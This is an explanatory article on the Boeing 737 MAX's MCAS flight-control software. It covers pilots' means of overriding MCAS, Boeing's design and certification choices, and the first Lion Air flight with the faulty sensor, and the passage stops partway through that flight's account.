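# The Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS and the override pilots could not use in time

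## How MCAS worked and how pilots could override it

The Boeing 737 MAX is a twin-engine airliner that entered service in 2017 as the successor to the 737 Next Generation (NG). Its flight control software had a function that the NG lacked, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from a pilot. On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Pilots could stop MCAS by moving either of two switches between their seats, just behind the thrust levers, which disconnected the motor through which it acted. The crew of flight 610 never used these switches. The flight 302 crew used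 them when the aircraft was already well out of balance, and later seem to have reconnected the motor. A different crew had the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft the evening before its last flight, and they used the switches and landed.

All of these pilots had an override right, a recognised authority to stop or reverse what an automatic system is doing. Their formal authority was what the rules, manuals and controls granted them, while their effective authority was what they could successfully do with that right in the conditions that arose. To judge their effective authority, we need to know what the pilots could move, what MCAS could move, and how fast.

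### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

A 737 pilot controls pitch, the rise and fall of the nose, with two kinds of surface at the tail. The elevators are hinged panels that move with the control column. Pulling the column raises the nose, and the panels return when the pilot lets go. The elevators are attached to the stabilizer, a small horizontal wing that pivots as a whole. The stabilizer stays where it was last set, so its angle gives the aircraft a lasting tendency to pitch up or down. Moving the stabilizer is called trimming.

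Pilots trim an aircraft so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. When the speed changes, a pilot holds the nose in place with the column, then moves the stabilizer until the column needs no force. If the stabilizer is at the wrong angle, the aircraft is mistrimmed, and a pilot has to keep pulling or pushing until the error is corrected. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of flight 610, lists the American certification limits on this force as 75 pounds (34 kg) for a short time with both hands on the column, and 10 pounds for a long time. Past a certain degree of mistrim, the elevators cannot balance the stabilizer, no matter how hard the pilot pulls or pushes.

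A single electric motor moves the stabilizer through a range of about 17 degrees. A scale in the cockpit shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, with 0 at full nose-down. The Seattle Times put level flight at 4.7 units. A trim wheel on each side of the centre stand turns whenever the stabilizer moves, and the pilots can also turn the wheels by hand.

The sensor at the root of both accidents measures the angle of attack (AoA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle until the airflow breaks away from the wing and the wing stalls. A vane on each side of the 737's nose swings to line up with the local airflow, and two devices inside it measure how far it has turned. One sends its measurement to a stall-warning computer, which drives the stick shaker, a motor with an off-centre weight that noisily vibrates the control column when a stall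 is near. A mechanical link joins the two columns, so both pilots feel the shaking whichever side it starts on. The other device sends its measurement to the unit that calculates airspeed and altitude for that side of the cockpit, which passes it on to the flight control computer.

One bad vane could therefore set off the stick shaker, distort one pilot's airspeed and altitude readings, and trigger MCAS at the same time. It could also bring up disagree alerts, which indicate that the left and right instruments differ. IAS DISAGREE appears when the two airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots for more than 5 seconds, and ALT DISAGREE appears when the two altitudes differ by more than 200 feet for more than 5 seconds.

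### Why the larger engines led to MCAS

The MAX's engines have a larger fan than the NG's, and the 737 sits low. Albright, a former US Air Force pilot who writes on flight safety, explains that Boeing moved the engines forward and up to keep them clear of the ground. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the NTSB, the American accident investigation body, reports that Boeing's tests and analysis showed that the engines and their casings, in their new position, pitched the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. The aircraft would then tend to tip further towards a stall when the pilot needed it to resist.

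Pilots feel resistance when they pull back on the column, and the certification rules do not allow that resistance to lessen as the aircraft approaches a stall. KNKT gives this as one reason for MCAS. The other was that Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like the NG that pilots could change over without simulator training, an aim that was as much commercial as technical. Boeing altered the aerodynamics and added MCAS, which trimmed the nose down as the angle of attack rose, so that the pilot had to pull harder to keep raising the nose.

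Official accounts of MCAS's purpose differ in emphasis. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), from the American aviation regulator, describes it as keeping the handling consistent with earlier 737s, whereas the House Transportation Committee (2020) wrote of "stability issues in certain flight conditions". Albright goes further and suggests that the MAX may be the first 737 to be inherently unstable. But the FAA (2020) found, in the rule that set the terms for the aircraft's return to service, that the MAX can continue to fly and land safely with MCAS inoperative. It is therefore hard to see MCAS as necessary for keeping the aircraft in the air. It corrected the feel of the controls in flight conditions that airline pilots were not supposed to enter.

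### The original logic, step by step

Boeing built MCAS as an extension of the Speed Trim System, which had long moved the stabilizer on 737s during manual flight to help hold the chosen speed. The software sat in both flight control computers, but only one computer was in charge on any given flight, and it used only the vane on its own side. The left computer took charge whenever the aircraft powered up, and after that the two alternated flight by flight. As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked like this:

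1. It could act only in flight, with the flaps fully up and the autopilot off.
2. When the one vane in use showed an angle of attack above a threshold, which varied with Mach number (speed relative to that of sound), MCAS ran the stabilizer towards nose-down. The higher the angle and the lower the speed, the further it could go.
3. When the measured angle dropped below a lower threshold, MCAS ran the stabilizer back to where it had started and reset.
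4. If a pilot used the electric trim switches, MCAS stopped at once. Five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, it was ready again, and if the reading was still high it sent a new nose-down command.

When the angle-of-attack vane works correctly, MCAS operates as a closed loop. The nose comes down, the angle of attack falls, and MCAS reverses its own trim. If the vane is stuck on a false high value, the loop breaks because lowering the nose no longer lowers the reading. The five-second repeat then dominates the system's behavior. KNKT reports that Boeing designed the repeat on the assumption that a pilot who trimmed would trim all the way back to neutral, so that each new command would start from a balanced aircraft.

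While the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS reset only when the pilot used the trim switches. Trimming against an unwanted force was the ordinary and correct reflex, but it allowed MCAS to activate again. A pilot who never touched the switches would have faced only one activation, and KNKT lists "stop trimming" among the ways out. To choose that option, a pilot would have needed to know how MCAS reset, and would still have had to hold the column against the trim from the first activation.

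KNKT reports that MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees a second. One activation could command up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high Mach numbers. A full activation at low speed therefore lasted a little over nine seconds (2.5 ÷ 0.27). The flight recorder data are consistent with this, as the NTSB reports first activations of ten seconds on flight 610 and nine on flight 302.

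The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each MCAS activation, not to the total, which is why The Seattle Times wrote that MCAS had, in effect, unlimited power. An aircraft trimmed for level flight at 4.7 units would be at 2.2 after one full activation. If the pilot then pressed the trim switch only briefly, MCAS would activate again five seconds later and reach the nose-down stop at 0 in about eight seconds. KNKT likewise concluded that two activations without correction were enough for full nose-down trim. Partial correction would only delay this. A pilot who restored 2.0 units after each loss of 2.5 would lose half a unit each time, and the sixth activation would reach the stop.

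### What the captain was entitled to do

Section 91.3 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority on it, and lets that pilot depart from the operating rules as far as an emergency requires. Annex 2 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which contains the international rules of the air, also gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. The training manual in use at Lion Air similarly allowed "necessary deviations from any regulation to meet the emergency", as quoted by KNKT. Indonesian rules also required the pilot in command to discontinue a flight when the aircraft became mechanically, electrically or structurally unairworthy.

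Pilots could counter MCAS with three controls: the control column, the electric trim switches and the cutout switches.

### The control column

When the nose drops, a pilot pulls back on the control column. On earlier 737s, this moved the elevators and also triggered switches that cut off any nose-down command to the stabilizer, whether it came from a computer or a pilot's thumb switch. A pilot could therefore stop a runaway trim motor by pulling against it, without first working out the cause.

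The MAX kept this column cutout for other trim commands but not for MCAS. KNKT found that Boeing had modified the switching module on the first officer's side so that the cutout for a backward pull did not operate while MCAS was active. The FAA confirms the change and explains that pilots usually reach a high angle of attack by pulling back, so the old cutout would have blocked MCAS when the aircraft met the conditions for it. The cutout worked normally again as soon as each MCAS command ended.

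The column could still raise the elevators, and Boeing reasoned that the elevators alone could counter an unwanted activation, but they were not enough against several activations that the crew had only partly trimmed out. Pilots had no particular reason to expect this difference from earlier 737s. After the first crash, HeraldNet reported that Dennis Tajer, an American Airlines captain and pilots' union spokesman, and others knew of no earlier notice about it.

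### The electric trim switches

Each control wheel has thumb switches that run the stabilizer motor, and these overrode MCAS. Pressing them stopped a nose-down command partway through. A pilot who held them until the column no longer took force to hold fully reversed the stabilizer movement MCAS had commanded, and could do so again each time MCAS activated.

The trim switches interrupted MCAS only temporarily, because it could activate again five seconds after the pilot released them. A crew relying on them had to notice every new activation and trim it out completely while flying the aircraft, talking to air traffic control and looking for the right checklist with the stick shaker going. The switches gave a pilot some effective authority over MCAS, but only while that pilot kept paying attention, and handing over the controls did not by itself transfer that authority to the other pilot.

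### The cutout switches

Moving either cutout switch to CUTOUT cut power to the stabilizer motor, so MCAS could not move the stabilizer while the switch stayed there. It also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. They then had to correct any remaining mistrim by turning the trim wheel by hand, which at high speed could take more strength than they had. It was therefore very important for pilots to trim the aircraft back to balance electrically before cutting the power.

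On the previous 737, the NG, the two switches did different things. Baker and Gates (2019), in *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*, compared flight manual documents for the two models. They found that the NG's left switch could disable the pilots' thumb switches, and the right one, labelled AUTO PILOT, could disable automatic trim alone. On the MAX, either switch disabled both the thumb switches and automatic trim. KNKT's description of the MAX wiring agrees, but the evidence for the NG is the two reporters' reading of the manuals. Boeing declined to explain the functions to them but did not deny the difference. It told KUOW, a Seattle radio station, that crews should use both switches on either model "regardless of each switch's individual functionality".

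Pilots moving from one model to the other would have learned little of this from the regulator. The FAA's *737 FSB Report* (2022) sets the minimum training for pilots changing between 737 models. The entry for the cutout switches in its differences table covers only "panel nomenclature", meaning the labels, and records no change of procedure. Baker and Gates found the same wording in the list that the FAA issued when the MAX entered service.

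Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told Baker and Gates that the rewiring mattered. With the old arrangement, he argued, Boeing could have told pilots after the Lion Air crash to flip only the AUTO PILOT switch, which would have disabled MCAS and left their thumb switches working. He believed the Ethiopian crew would then have lived. Boeing answered that its procedure had always called for flipping both switches. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, defended the simpler design, arguing that someone pulling on the control column with 80 to 100 pounds of force is in no condition to choose between two switches. Tajer and a veteran 737 test pilot could think of no procedure that used only one switch.

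These positions conflict less than they seem to. Under the checklist at the time, a crew with the old wiring would also have moved both switches and lost electric trim, so the rewiring alone took away nothing that pilots had been trained to use. Lemme's argument depends on a new instruction that people who knew what MCAS did could have written after October 2018 if the switches had not been rewired.

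### The runaway stabilizer procedure

Only one checklist called for the cutout switches, the runaway stabilizer procedure, which covers a stabilizer that moves without a command. In the NTSB's summary, the crew holds the column firmly, disengages the autopilot and automatic throttle if they are on, sets the cutout switches to CUTOUT, and trims by hand. According to Baker and Gates, a note at the foot of the checklist suggested using electric trim to relieve the forces before cutting the power. Boeing counted on pilots knowing the procedure as memory items, the first steps of an emergency checklist, which a crew must carry out by heart before opening the book.

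Pilots can use the memorised runaway stabilizer checklist only once they have recognised the condition. In the classic case, the trim motor runs continuously in one direction. KNKT points out that a false MCAS activation looked very different. The stabilizer moved for some seconds and stopped, responded to the pilot's thumb switch, and then stayed still for five seconds before moving again. The trim wheels turned visibly, and the FAA regards the sight and sound of them as sufficient notice that the stabilizer is moving. But 737 pilots were used to seeing the wheels turn in manual flight, because the Speed Trim System turned them routinely, and KNKT thought that the stick shaker might have drowned out the sound. A pilot who noticed the movement could easily mistake it for the Speed Trim System, especially since the MAX's flight manual did not describe MCAS.

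## Design and certification, 2011–2017

When Boeing assessed the effects of a false MCAS activation, it assumed the pilots would notice the unwanted trim within seconds and stop it. Boeing based its severity rating for the fault on this assumption, and the rating determined how much protection the design needed. MCAS therefore went into service relying on one sensor at a time, with the pilots as the safeguard if that sensor failed.

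Much of the evidence about Boeing's internal discussions comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation, and its conclusions about Boeing and the FAA are harsh. But it quotes emails, test records and interviews at length, so readers can often judge the evidence for themselves.

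### The aim of avoiding simulator training

In 2011, Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320 and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. This appealed to airlines partly because their 737 pilots would need little retraining.

The FAA rates the training pilots need to switch between versions of an aircraft on a scale from Level A to Level E. Level A may mean reading a bulletin. Level B can consist of lectures, videos or computer lessons followed by a test, and Level E takes place in a full flight simulator or the aircraft. Boeing wanted pilots to move from the NG to the MAX with Level B training at most. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee's staff that this was a "design objective". In a May 2013 email, he put the limit at 16 hours. He named a change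 to the autopilot, which the addition of MCAS had made necessary, as one of the risks to this limit.

Under a December 2011 contract, Boeing would have to take at least $1 million off the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines, the first American customer, if the FAA required simulator training. By January 2017, Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

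In 2013, a Boeing engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed to the MAX, a calculated speed that can be compared with the measured one, as on Boeing's 787. Managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing also obtained an FAA exception from the requirement for a modern crew alerting system, which displays faults centrally and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The FAA accepted that installing one on a 737 would be impractical and too expensive. Neither decision was about MCAS, but a faulty angle-of-attack vane also distorts one pilot's airspeed reading and sets off several warnings at once, and both systems might have helped a crew understand what was happening.

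### How MCAS grew

Boeing first wanted MCAS for a certification test called a high-speed wind-up turn, in which the aircraft flies at a high angle of attack. Test pilots felt the control column slacken during this maneuver. Engineers considered adding small metal vanes to the wings to improve the airflow, but these did not solve the problem, so the engineers turned to software.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the original MCAS could activate only when the measured angle of attack and G-force were both high. G-force rises when an aircraft turns or pulls up hard, so a false reading from one angle-of-attack vane would not have been enough to activate this version in ordinary flight. It could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees.

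Test pilots later found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's engineers presented a redesign to the MAX's leaders at Everett, Washington. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, approved it. MCAS could now activate at low speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit. Air flows over the tail with less force at low speed, so the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. An aircraft can approach a stall slowly without any unusual G-force, so requiring unusual G-force would have kept MCAS from activating in such cases. As delivered, MCAS needed only a high angle-of-attack reading from one vane.

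The larger limit gave pilots much more to correct. KNKT gives a rate of 0.27 degrees a second for the delivered aircraft. At that rate, the stabilizer would reach the smaller limit of 0.6 degrees in a little over two seconds. A pilot who reacted after four seconds would find it stopped, with 0.6 degrees to trim back. With the limit at 2.5 degrees, the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees by then and would still be moving.

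Boeing had already built a more restricted MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. The tanker's version took readings from at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. The MAX's version had none of these safeguards by the time airlines received it.

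Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers, none of whom he directly supervised.

### How the hazard rating set the level of protection

Under American certification rules, a manufacturer is expected to work out how its systems could fail and how much harm each failure would do. Boeing did this for MCAS in a functional hazard assessment, which rates each hazard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The more severe the rating, the stricter the safety requirements for the equipment, crew procedures and crew training.

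Boeing used the term "uncommanded MCAS" for an activation when flight conditions did not require it. The NTSB found that Boeing had rated this hazard "major" for normal flight, even if MCAS moved the stabilizer to the limit of its authority. Boeing used "major" for a hazard that had a remote probability of occurring and could reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or the backup in its systems, or increase the crew's workload. Boeing then had to show only that every system supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard.

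A major rating did not require a second angle-of-attack sensor, but a catastrophic rating would have made the single sensor very hard to defend, because under FAA guidance no single component failure should result in a catastrophe. The House committee quotes this principle from guidance for small aircraft, but the guidance for airliners follows the same fail-safe principle, under which manufacturers should consider the effects of single and combined failures.

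The rating in turn depended on what the pilots would do, because trim that is a nuisance when the crew stops it after a few seconds can destroy the aircraft if nobody stops it.

### The assumptions about pilots

Boeing told the NTSB that it had assessed the MCAS hazards in a simulator using assumptions drawn from FAA guidance. The NTSB lists four:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counter it by moving the controls in the ordinary way, without a special procedure.
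- Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by retrimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews carry out their memory items to remove or limit the failure.

Boeing already used these assumptions about pilot response for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. In its flight test guide, the FAA told manufacturers to treat the heavy control forces after a failure as brief, because the pilot would trim them away.

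In 2019, Boeing explained to the NTSB how it had applied this reasoning to MCAS. It had assumed that a crew would notice unwanted trim from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column, and could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim. It had also assumed that the crew would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it, but false MCAS trim came in bursts.

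Federal guidance allowed pilots about four seconds to respond, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, and Boeing's own documents gave about the same figure as a typical reaction time. KNKT analyses the crew's initial response separately from the time at which they recognise a flight control failure. A pilot may quickly pull back on the column when the nose drops without knowing what is pushing it down, and that response would not lead the pilot to the cutout switches.

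### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested its rating with pilots in an engineering simulator. According to the NTSB, Boeing entered a trim command that moved the stabilizer at the same speed and for the same length of time as MCAS would have. The pilots had to respond as the trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose went down.

Boeing did not simulate any of the failures that could make MCAS activate falsely, such as a vane reading falsely high. The pilots in the simulator therefore had no stick shaker, IAS DISAGREE alert or ALT DISAGREE alert, although one bad vane could trigger all three. The stabilizer trim safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not cover these effects either.

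Boeing said the tests were about how pilots responded to uncommanded MCAS, whatever had caused it. But the cause affected what the crew saw and heard. A fault confined to the trim system might well produce only unwanted trim, which was the only problem pilots faced in the tests. A failed vane would rarely produce unwanted trim alone, because the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude displays used the same vane as MCAS.

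An early simulator run had already given reason to doubt the rating. The House committee reports that in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in July 2015 in an internal document on MCAS's requirements, which attributed the result to an inability to stop the aircraft from going too fast and gave the typical reaction time as about four seconds. At least six versions of the document, from 2015 to 2018, included the test result.

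The committee treats this run as evidence that a professional test pilot was slow to recognise the fault, but Boeing's document refers to a "slow reaction time scenario", which could also describe a deliberate delay to see what would happen. In either case, Boeing knew that an activation it rated as major could become catastrophic if the pilot took about six seconds longer than usual to react. The July 2015 document still gave MCAS's limit as 0.6 degrees, so the larger movement that Boeing approved in 2016 cannot explain the result.

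The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots about this result. Boeing responded that no rule required it to share the documents. The committee accepted this but called the decision not to share them inexcusable.

Accounts differ on whether Boeing rechecked the rating after the March 2016 redesign. The NTSB writes that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator and that the rating stayed the same. The House committee, citing a Boeing presentation to the FAA, writes that Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system or to analyse single and multiple failures. Both may be partly right, because pilots could have tried the larger stabilizer movement in the simulator without anyone working through how a failed vane would affect the rest of the cockpit.

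### From the assumed response to a single sensor

Boeing's reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Pilots notice false MCAS trim within a few seconds and counter it.
2. The fault therefore costs them some effort and some control, but not the aircraft, so its rating is "major".
3. A major rating does not require a second sensor, so MCAS can rely on one vane.
4. One false reading can therefore activate MCAS, and the pilots will deal with it as in step 1.

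Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to unwanted trim were flawed because the false reading that activates MCAS also triggers other warnings, leaving pilots with several problems to sort out at once. The single-sensor design made false activations more likely, and it made them likely to come with these other warnings, which Boeing had left out of its tests. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses, and it later recommended changes to how manufacturers test their assumptions about those responses.

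A second weakness is that the rating used one expected reaction for all pilots. Suppose that a false activation is catastrophic only when the crew responds too slowly. The chance of a catastrophe from this cause is then:

P(catastrophe) = P(false activation) × P(crew responds too slowly, given a false activation)

Relying on a prompt response means setting the last term at or near zero. Boeing's 2012 result was a reason to ask how large that term really was. Estimating it would have been difficult, since a joint FAA and industry study had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

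The chance of a false activation was not negligible either. Angle-of-attack vanes stick out of the fuselage near the nose, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. The House committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. It also cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s of damage to these sensors on American aircraft. The counts cover many aircraft types and give no failure rate per flight, but they show that the FAA and the industry had ample experience with faulty vanes.

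### Questions from Boeing's own engineers

Boeing employees raised concerns about MCAS before the MAX entered service. In December 2015, an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS left the plane "vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures" or whether some checking occurred. The engineer was also an authorized representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA allows to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing kept MCAS reliant on a single sensor.

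On 13 June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS was working against his attempts to trim the aircraft during a low-speed manoeuvre. An engineer saw in the flight data that MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate and recommended that Boeing investigate. Two days later, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately.

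That answer was wrong for the kind of fault that later occurred. A computer may detect that a sensor has stopped working, but it is harder to detect that a working sensor is giving a false angle. MCAS did not compare its vane's reading with the other vane's, so it kept acting on the false reading.

Another engineer asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but said a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could eventually end up with "a large mistrim", which is what happens when a crew only partly trims out each activation. At a review on 22 June, the participants called the matter an "easy fix" that broke no real requirement, and left the design unchanged.

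Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its engineers and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and repeated MCAS activations, but had concluded that a redesign was unnecessary because crews could manage with well-understood techniques and procedures. The company had rated the hazard as major for the same reason. The committee argues that the resulting design violated Boeing's own requirements that MCAS not interfere with recovery from a dive or have any "objectionable interaction" with the pilot's flying.

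### What the FAA reviewed

The FAA might have questioned the assumption about pilots, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. The FAA at first kept approval of the stabilizer safety analysis, which covered MCAS, but delegated it to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it also delegated approval of the safety analysis for the automatic flight system, after rejecting a version that needed corrections. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

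Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the FAA and foreign regulators that MCAS had been expanded to operate at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version operate during certification flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries that examined the certification in 2019, found that the certification plans and some of the safety documents did not describe the expansion, and that information about MCAS had reached separate FAA groups in fragments. So some FAA staff could have known about the change while others approved documents that left it out.

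The panel believed that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have asked for an issue paper, a document the agency uses to examine a particular certification question. Such a paper would probably have identified the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. None of the 88 issue papers in the MAX's certification was specifically about MCAS.

After the first crash, FAA staff drafted a review of the certification, which the agency never completed. According to the House committee, which read the draft, the reviewers found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. If the reviewers were right, the rules allowed Boeing to rely on pilots in this way, test them without the alerts, and not disclose the slow simulator result.

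### Why the manuals left MCAS out

Pilots could not prepare for a false MCAS activation unless they knew that MCAS existed. A Boeing design document of November 2012 included a cockpit light that would have given them a sign of the system. The light would have come on only when MCAS failed to activate, not when it activated by mistake. Boeing dropped it and used the existing SPEED TRIM FAIL light instead. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, said the existing light already covered the function.

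In the spring of 2013, Boeing employees discussed what to call the new software. According to their records, presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact", and "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" through changes to manuals and training. They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the Speed Trim System. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

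The description was technically correct, and Boeing points out that it repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS by name and called it new. The House committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA such information, but objects that employees chose the description to limit cost, training and scrutiny. The employees' own words support that objection.

On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Boeing's leaders approved the stronger MCAS, the 737's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, emailed the FAA asking to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew, or whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the email. In January 2017, Forkner also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the table of differences between the NG and the MAX for pilots.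 American prosecutors later pursued a criminal case over the omission.

Boeing told the FAA that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. This was a fair description when the sensor was working, since airline pilots rarely approach a stall. But if the sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could activate during an ordinary climb, soon after the crew raised the flaps. Pilots were therefore most likely to encounter it on routine flights, when they had no reason to expect it.

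Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, defended the decision before the committee in October 2019. He said that the manuals should give pilots what they need to fly the aircraft, without the details of each system or more information than was useful. This argument has merit, because a long manual can bury the important points and a crew can cut power to the stabilizer without knowing why it is moving. But it holds only if pilots can easily recognise a false MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, which Boeing had also assumed for the hazard rating. If they can't, they need a description of MCAS. At the same hearing, Hamilton said Boeing now understood that pilots wanted more information and would put it in the manuals.

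The committee found it hard to tell whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had judged badly. Either way, pilots had the formal authority and the switches to stop MCAS, but their manuals did not mention the system.

### The AOA DISAGREE alert that did not work

The MAX had one alert, AOA DISAGREE, that could have pointed to the failed vane. It comes on when the left and right angle-of-attack readings differ. The alert was a standard feature of the approved design, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of the MAX fleet.

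Because of a fault in the display software, the alert appeared only on aircraft that also had an angle-of-attack indicator, an option most airlines had not bought. Boeing publicly blamed its software supplier. The House committee found that Boeing had itself tested the software in July 2015, missed the problem and approved that version.

In August 2017, five months after the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing noticed a fault in the alert that warns pilots when the angle-of-attack sensors disagree. It asked the supplier to correct the fault but planned to wait until 2020, so that the change would coincide with the introduction of the larger MAX 10. An authorized representative agreed to the delay. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the first crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

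Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, agreed that the safety regulations did not require it. But he told the committee that once the alert was part of the approved design, it had to work on every MAX.

A working alert would have told the crew, or the mechanics after the flight, that the two vanes disagreed, but it is unclear how much this would have helped. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, and it would have added one more message to a cockpit already crowded with them. It also would not have led a crew directly to the cutout switches, because the manuals did not connect a bad vane with the stabilizer. Lion Air's pilots had reason to expect this warning. Their operations manual of 16 August 2018, which Boeing supplied a year after finding the fault, explained how the alert worked and did not mention that it was inoperative on their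 aircraft.

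## Two Lion Air flights with the same fault, October 2018

Boeing had assumed that pilots would notice unwanted trim within seconds and stop it. In October 2018, two Lion Air crews had the same fault on the same aircraft, PK-LQP, on consecutive flights that took off about nine hours apart. The first crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, and the second never did. KNKT reconstructed both flights from the flight data recorder. It also had the cockpit voice recording of the second flight, but its account of what the first crew saw and said relies largely on what they remembered.

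### A replacement sensor with a 21-degree error

The aircraft first had a different problem. On 26 October, on a flight from Tianjin in China to Manado in Indonesia, amber flags replaced the airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's display. The flags reappeared on several later flights, but not on a short return trip between Denpasar and Lombok. After the crash, investigators found an intermittent break in the wiring of one of the two measuring devices inside the left angle-of-attack sensor. The device failed only when cold, and the aircraft had stayed low, in warmer air, on the Lombok trip.

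Engineers reset circuit breakers, the self-tests then passed, and the aircraft went back into service. By the morning of 28 October the flags had returned, and the automatic throttle had disconnected during a take-off run. The engineer in Denpasar decided to replace the sensor. The airport had no spare, so the aircraft waited until the evening for one from Batam.

The new sensor cleared the flags, but it read about 21 degrees too high. It had come off another airline's 737 in 2017, and Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had given it a new vane and recalibrated it. In December 2018, investigators visited the company to see how such an error could arise. One instrument its technicians used to read angles had a switch that made it measure from an arbitrary starting point instead of true zero. With the switch in that position, the investigators miscalibrated both measuring devices in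 another sensor by 25 degrees, and the sensor still passed the tests required for return to service. KNKT could only call this a possible explanation, because searchers identified no part of the Lion Air sensor in the wreckage.

The check after installation should have caught the error. Denpasar did not have the special fixture for the check, so the engineer there used the alternative method of moving the vane to its upper stop, centre and lower stop and reading the angles off the stall-warning computer. When the NTSB and Boeing later tried this method on a sensor set about 33 degrees out, the computer showed −31.9 degrees at the centre position, outside the permitted range of five degrees either side of zero. KNKT concluded that the method would also have exposed an error of 21 degrees. The Denpasar engineer said the sensor had passed but had not recorded the angles, although the maintenance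 company's procedures required it. The engineer supplied photographs as evidence of the test, but KNKT found that those of the stall-warning computer came from a different aircraft. KNKT could not determine whether the test had been successful.

The new fault was worse for the pilots than the old one. The aircraft's computers had recognised the old sensor's signal as invalid and removed the readings that depended on it, so the captain could see that his instruments had failed. The new sensor sent a steady, plausible signal. Recorder data from the next two flights show the two vanes disagreeing by about 21 degrees, but no sensor failure on the left side. The pilots had no display of either angle.

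### Flight 043: recognising the runaway

Flight 043 left Denpasar for Jakarta at about 14:20 UTC on 28 October with 182 passengers. (Times in this section are in UTC, seven hours behind Jakarta, unless marked as local.) The engineer had told the captain about the flags and the new sensor, and the captain mentioned the sensor in his briefing to the crew. An off-duty first officer qualified on the MAX was travelling to Jakarta in the cockpit jump seat.

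The stick shaker started just after lift-off, and the captain, who was flying, noticed IAS DISAGREE at about 400 feet. He held the nose at 15 degrees and kept take-off thrust. He then gave control to the first officer and compared both displays with the standby instruments, which showed that his own display was wrong. KNKT's narrative puts a first comparison before the handover, but its analysis puts the handover first and suggests that he already distrusted his side of the cockpit because he knew its recent history.

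The first officer now had the controls and the reliable display, and the captain was free to look at everything else. They completed the steps pilots memorize for unreliable airspeed. As the captain looked down to take out the handbook of emergency checklists, the pilot on the jump seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain told the first officer to raise the nose. The first officer said the column was heavy, and the captain advised trimming. At 14:25:46 the captain made an urgency call, one step below a distress call, and got permission to keep flying straight ahead.

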